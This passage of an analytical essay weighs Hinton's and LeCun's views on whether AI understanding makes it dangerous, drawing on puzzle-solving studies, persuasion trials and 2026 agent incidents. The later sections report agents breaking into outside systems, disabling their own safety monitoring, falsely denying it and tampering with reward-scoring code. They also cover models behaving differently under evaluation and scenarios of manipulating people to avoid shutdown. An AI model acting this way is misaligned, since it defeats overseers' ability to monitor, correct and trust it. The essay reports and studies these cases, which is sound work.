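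Asking the same question several times can also serve as a check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which needs 1,048,575 moves, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. A program made new calls to the model for each move, giving it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the input stayed short. The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were more often wrong, and kept asking until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. All the moves were correct.

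If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the program requires a lead of *k* votes on each of *s* moves, the chance of a perfect solution is at least

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With *p* = 0.999 and ten discs, requiring a lead of one vote is the same as having no check, and the chance of finishing without an error is 36 per cent. A lead of two raises it to 99.9 per cent, and a lead of three gives the same chance for the full million moves. The method shows that errors in execution can be removed with little extra computation when they are occasional and independent of one another. It doesn't show that the model can plan, since people supplied the strategy and a program divided up the work and kept track of the discs.

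Voting can make a step less accurate when a model usually gives the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on checkers jumping, again supplying the strategy. The models handled most moves easily, but on a few positions OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and it kept giving the same wrong answer. If a model is right on 40 per cent of its attempts at such a move, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it 2 per cent of the time. With voting, o4-mini finished 16 per cent of puzzles with 12 pieces of each colour and none with 13.

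Different models got stuck at different positions, so the positions themselves were probably not hard. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model write out eight moves at a time wherever its votes disagreed, starting from the current position or the one before, and took the votes from these longer runs. If the first move was a mistake, the later ones often made that apparent, and the model could correct itself. With this change, o4-mini finished 56 per cent of the puzzles with 12 pieces a side and 76 per cent of those with 13. A model needs some context to notice its mistakes, but too much lets errors build up.

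Results also depend on what a checker tests. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work together on the Tower of Hanoi, taking turns. In most trials the models made no illegal moves but shifted discs back and forth without ever finishing, so a checker that tested only whether moves were legal would have approved every one.

### Software tasks that take a day

In software development, an agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) gets an error immediately when its code doesn't run, and it can often run tests to check whether the code does what it should. It can then undo a mistake and try something else. The models Apple tested, by contrast, had to produce a complete list of moves with no simulator to flag errors.

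METR measures how far agents get under these more forgiving conditions. It times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. One of its researchers wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the start of the year, about five hours. Her January forecasts for 2026 seemed much too conservative to her a month later. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post. At that pace, five hours becomes a full working day in under three months, and the strongest agents of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR needed longer tasks to keep measuring because most of its original ones had taken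 people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

The time a task takes people is a poor guide to how many steps an agent has to get right the first time. At four seconds a move, a person could write out the solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi in a little over an hour. The reasoning-trained models of early 2025 couldn't do that, yet within a year a model could do half of the software tasks that take people five hours. Some of this difference is progress, since these were different models. But the puzzle allows no mistakes in 1,023 moves, while programmers can fix most of their mistakes as they work.

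An agent with a five-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. Poleg points out in *The Task Horizon* that the measure describes performance on test tasks, not on every job an agent could do. Tests also catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. If an agent misreads what its user wanted, its code may run perfectly and pass every check the agent wrote, with the error still in it.

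## Does the danger depend on whether models understand?

In 2023, Hinton thought language models were dangerous because they understood. An agent can also do harm because it misunderstands its user. These can be different harms, so it matters which ones require understanding.

### The argument as a chain

Hinton never set out his argument step by step, but the 2023 interview with CBS News contains all the parts:

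1. Models understand what they read.
2. Within about five years they may well reason better than people.
3. They will be very good at convincing people.
4. They can write computer code, and could use it to modify themselves.
5. They might come to want control, and so might take over.

Hinton gave the third step when Pelley asked why people couldn't simply turn off a system that became malevolent. He replied that it would be able to manipulate them. He called the fourth step "a serious worry" because a system might escape control by rewriting itself. He was least definite about the last step, saying that "it's not clear we can stop them ever wanting to".

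A system might need only one of persuasion and code, since either could get it past human control. But it needs both reasoning and the wish for control, because a highly capable system that never seeks control remains a tool, and people can easily stop one that seeks control but reasons poorly.

Only the first step of Hinton's argument mentions understanding. He used it as a reason to expect the later steps, since a system that understands what it reads should get better at reasoning, persuading and finding ways round obstacles. That inference mattered in 2023, when there was little other evidence. Where researchers can now measure an ability directly, they no longer have to infer it from understanding.

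### Three views of the step from understanding to danger

The best argument for Hinton's view is that understanding lets a system pursue a bad aim more effectively and makes this harder to spot. A program that doesn't understand its situation tends to fail clumsily, and somebody notices. A program that understands its situation can work out that a supervisor is likely to stop it, and can look for a way to avoid that.

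LeCun's case has several independent parts. According to The Decoder, he argued in a December 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, that language models lack a basic understanding of physical reality and can't truly plan. He also argued there that a system becomes dangerous only when it is autonomous, so today's models pose no existential threat. In 2023 he had argued that the wish to dominate comes from being a social species, which machines are not. For more capable future systems, he proposes building in fixed goals and guardrails that rule out certain actions. He could therefore concede that models understand a good deal and still not be afraid. The guardrails are the weak part of his case, because engineers would have to write them for situations nobody has yet met.

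Others think the danger depends on what a system can do and what people let it do. Marcus had said in 2023 that models might escape control because they didn't know what they were doing. That November, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, he assessed a public dispute between Hinton and LeCun. He thought LeCun was right about understanding but had no plausible argument about risk, "just a hope that everything turn out alright". If an agent that holds a company's passwords deletes the wrong database, the data are gone whatever the agent understood. But an agent that had understood what its user meant would have left the data alone, so more understanding makes a system safer against this kind of harm.

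People hold every combination of opinions about whether models understand and whether they are dangerous. In 2023 Ng agreed with Hinton that models understand but did not share his alarm. Marcus was alarmed too, though he did not think models understand. Both positions are consistent. Ng and Hinton disagreed about whether an AI could outwit billions of people, and agreeing that models understand does not settle that.

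### Can models persuade people?

Researchers have tested persuasion more thoroughly than any other step after reasoning. The largest trial is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

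On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points in nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved it by 11.8. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, about two fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained. The table shows how much more persuasive several changes made the models.

| Change | Gain in points |
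|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

With the help of the second model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasion at this level doesn't require a giant company.

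In the trial, models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hinton had expected models to learn manipulation from novels and Machiavelli, but two subtler techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

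The claims were often wrong. When researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But when they told a Llama model to invent its facts, it was no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

A smaller trial had suggested that personal information matters more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people, which would raise an even chance to 64.4 per cent. Without the information, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

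The paper originally stated that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the information than without it. In September 2026 the group withdrew that statement in an *Author Correction* because it was based on a miscalculation. The difference is 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 128 per cent. The trial still shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat people, but it is unclear how much the information helped.

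The correction weakens one argument that connects persuasion to understanding. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, argued that LeCun relies on people understanding AI well enough to control it, and that models could come to understand people better than people understand them. He cited a psychologist's finding that GPT-4 answered 95 per cent of classic questions about what other people think and know, up from 40 per cent for GPT-3. He also cited a study in which models used background information better than people did, as Salvi and colleagues reported. But the classic questions may have been in the training data. In the much larger trial, knowing the listener added less than half a point.

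### Faster than champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar method to test models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against experts, and gave the human persuaders cash prizes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves.

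| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Leading debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Leading debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching included practice against the model that had beaten them. The coaching narrowed the gap, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

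The models sent replies of 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, which is hard to do without following an argument, but its lead had come from volume. Listeners were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since whether they felt that the other side had lied had almost no connection with the share of false claims in the conversation.

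The models also increased charitable donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something neutral, those who had talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donors' later giving showed no effect either. These results make it less likely that a few chats could permanently shift a whole country's politics. So does a separate trial in Nature, which Bailey and Torres (2025) describe in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. In that trial, about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her.

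Persuasion that fades would still be enough in Hinton's example of the off switch, where a system has to win an argument only once. Of the people who at first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. But these were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and nothing depended on their answers. A guard whose job is to switch off a machine, and who expects it to argue against it, would be harder to persuade, and nobody has tested whether a model could do it.

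### How much of their own code do models write?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Hinton told the American programme *Firing Line* in November 2026 that it writes almost all of the code at Anthropic and has greatly sped up research there. 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the interview. Hinton doesn't work at Anthropic, so he was repeating what others had told him.

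In 2023 Hinton worried about systems that write code to modify themselves. That is a stronger claim than that models write code for AI companies, because a language model's abilities lie in its weights, whereas the code determines how a company trains the next model. He says that researchers used to change the networks' structure and way of learning, and that AI has now begun to do this too. That is a form of self-improvement, but so far it happens inside companies, where people decide what to train and whether to use it. The share of code that a model writes doesn't measure how many of the decisions it makes, or how carefully anyone reads the code.

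So models can do the work that the fourth step requires. The fifth step is about whether a model would use that ability to get away from its makers.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The best-known case came in July, when agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

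On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI said the agents might have been "benign" but too persistent in finishing their tasks, though it had no satisfying explanation.

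In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He added that many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI made the same criticism that week, but cited it as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. If developers can't build a secure sandbox, that is a reason to worry about their systems whether or not the systems understand anything.

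Hinton told the story differently in November. Without naming a company, he said that agents had escaped their limits, learned to communicate with one another and decided to cheat. He said they tried to break into another company's system to find and change the code that scored their work, so that they would earn the reward without solving the problem properly.

The two accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. In both, the agents were pursuing a result that people had set for them, but the accounts differ on the means. Nobody asked for the break-in or the false denial, so it is too generous to say the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". But better containment might well have stopped the break-in, as LeCun says.

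### Would models seek control?

Hinton expected models to treat control as a useful subgoal, and the 2026 cases are some evidence for a small version of this. An agent that weakens its monitoring, or tries to get at the code that scores it, is trying to control part of its surroundings as a means to an end. This can happen without any instruction that mentions control or any wish to dominate, so LeCun's point about social species doesn't rule it out.

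This is still far from a takeover. In OpenAI's cases, the agents got round an obstacle to a particular task. The published accounts don't show an agent that kept gathering power after finishing its task, or that worked towards control over months. Nor do they show how common such behaviour is, because they describe 19 cases without giving the number of tasks that went normally. OpenAI's uncertainty about the cause also matters, because more careful training may fix the behaviour if the agents were just too persistent, but if they had learned that monitoring gets in the way of reward, a more capable agent might simply hide its behaviour better.

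Experiments have produced a more deliberate kind of deception. Wright describes a 2024 test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers let models find a fake memo saying that the models were still being evaluated and would not be released if they failed. Several models then behaved as their evaluators wanted more often during the evaluation than afterwards. The models were protecting harmless aims that the researchers had given them, and the researchers had arranged the conflict between those aims and what the evaluators wanted. The test shows that models could deceive people to keep an aim, but it is weak evidence about which aims they would have in ordinary use.

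The wish for control can also come from people. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that the concentration of power through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the related possibility that persuasive models could strengthen those who can afford them or those who build them. The persuasion trials support this fear more directly than they support Hinton's, because all the models in them were following a person's instructions to persuade.

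### What Hinton and LeCun say now

Hinton still thinks the models understand. He told the Big Technology Podcast that today's systems already understand us and that the technology had advanced faster than he expected. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (June 2026) reports his prediction, at 78, that AI will surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. He had once thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was ten or twenty years away. By November, after talking to people inside the big technology companies, he thought it might come within a few years.

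He changed his mind, though the reason he gave was that insiders are worried, which outsiders can't check. The mathematical results of 2026 also support his new view, and he said the systems are already better at mathematics than nearly all mathematicians. He rated current models as roughly human-level at persuasion, although in written conversation they had already beaten every group of people that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

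He has also changed his proposed remedy. In 2023 he said it would be great if people could stop machines from ever wanting control. He now thinks that people won't be able to stay in charge of systems much cleverer than themselves, and that the systems must therefore care about people as a mother cares about a baby. He believes training might achieve this, but said hardly anyone is researching how. He thinks current training produces systems that are very clever and obsessed with reward. The agents that tampered with their own scoring illustrate the worry, but no experiment shows that the remedy would work.

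When the moderator of the December 2025 debate asked whether language models understand, Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of", according to TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*. Brown pointed to olympiad problems that the models couldn't have seen before. LeCun repeated his view that understanding drawn from text alone is superficial, and added that no robot can yet clear a dinner table. They also disagreed about risk. Brown warned that systems might develop their own goals and deceive people, but both thought a renaissance more likely than doom.

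LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in the limits of language models. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that the models' skill with language fools people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that in Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. He also said that, except in mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated.

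The exception is large, because his 2023 calculation implied that long answers would go wrong, and he now exempts the long proofs and programs of 2026. Skill with software is also what an agent needs to break into another company's computers. He has therefore conceded some of what the models can do, apparently because of evidence, without becoming more worried about them. In Seoul he gave other reasons for not worrying. He said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear all at once, and that developing it with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. Hinton complained in November that the United States has almost no such standards.

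LeCun and Hinton now make different predictions about the agents. If LeCun is right, competent engineers can build sandboxes that contain them, and incidents like those of 2026 should become rare even as the agents improve. Hinton expects much cleverer systems to escape any controls people put on them.
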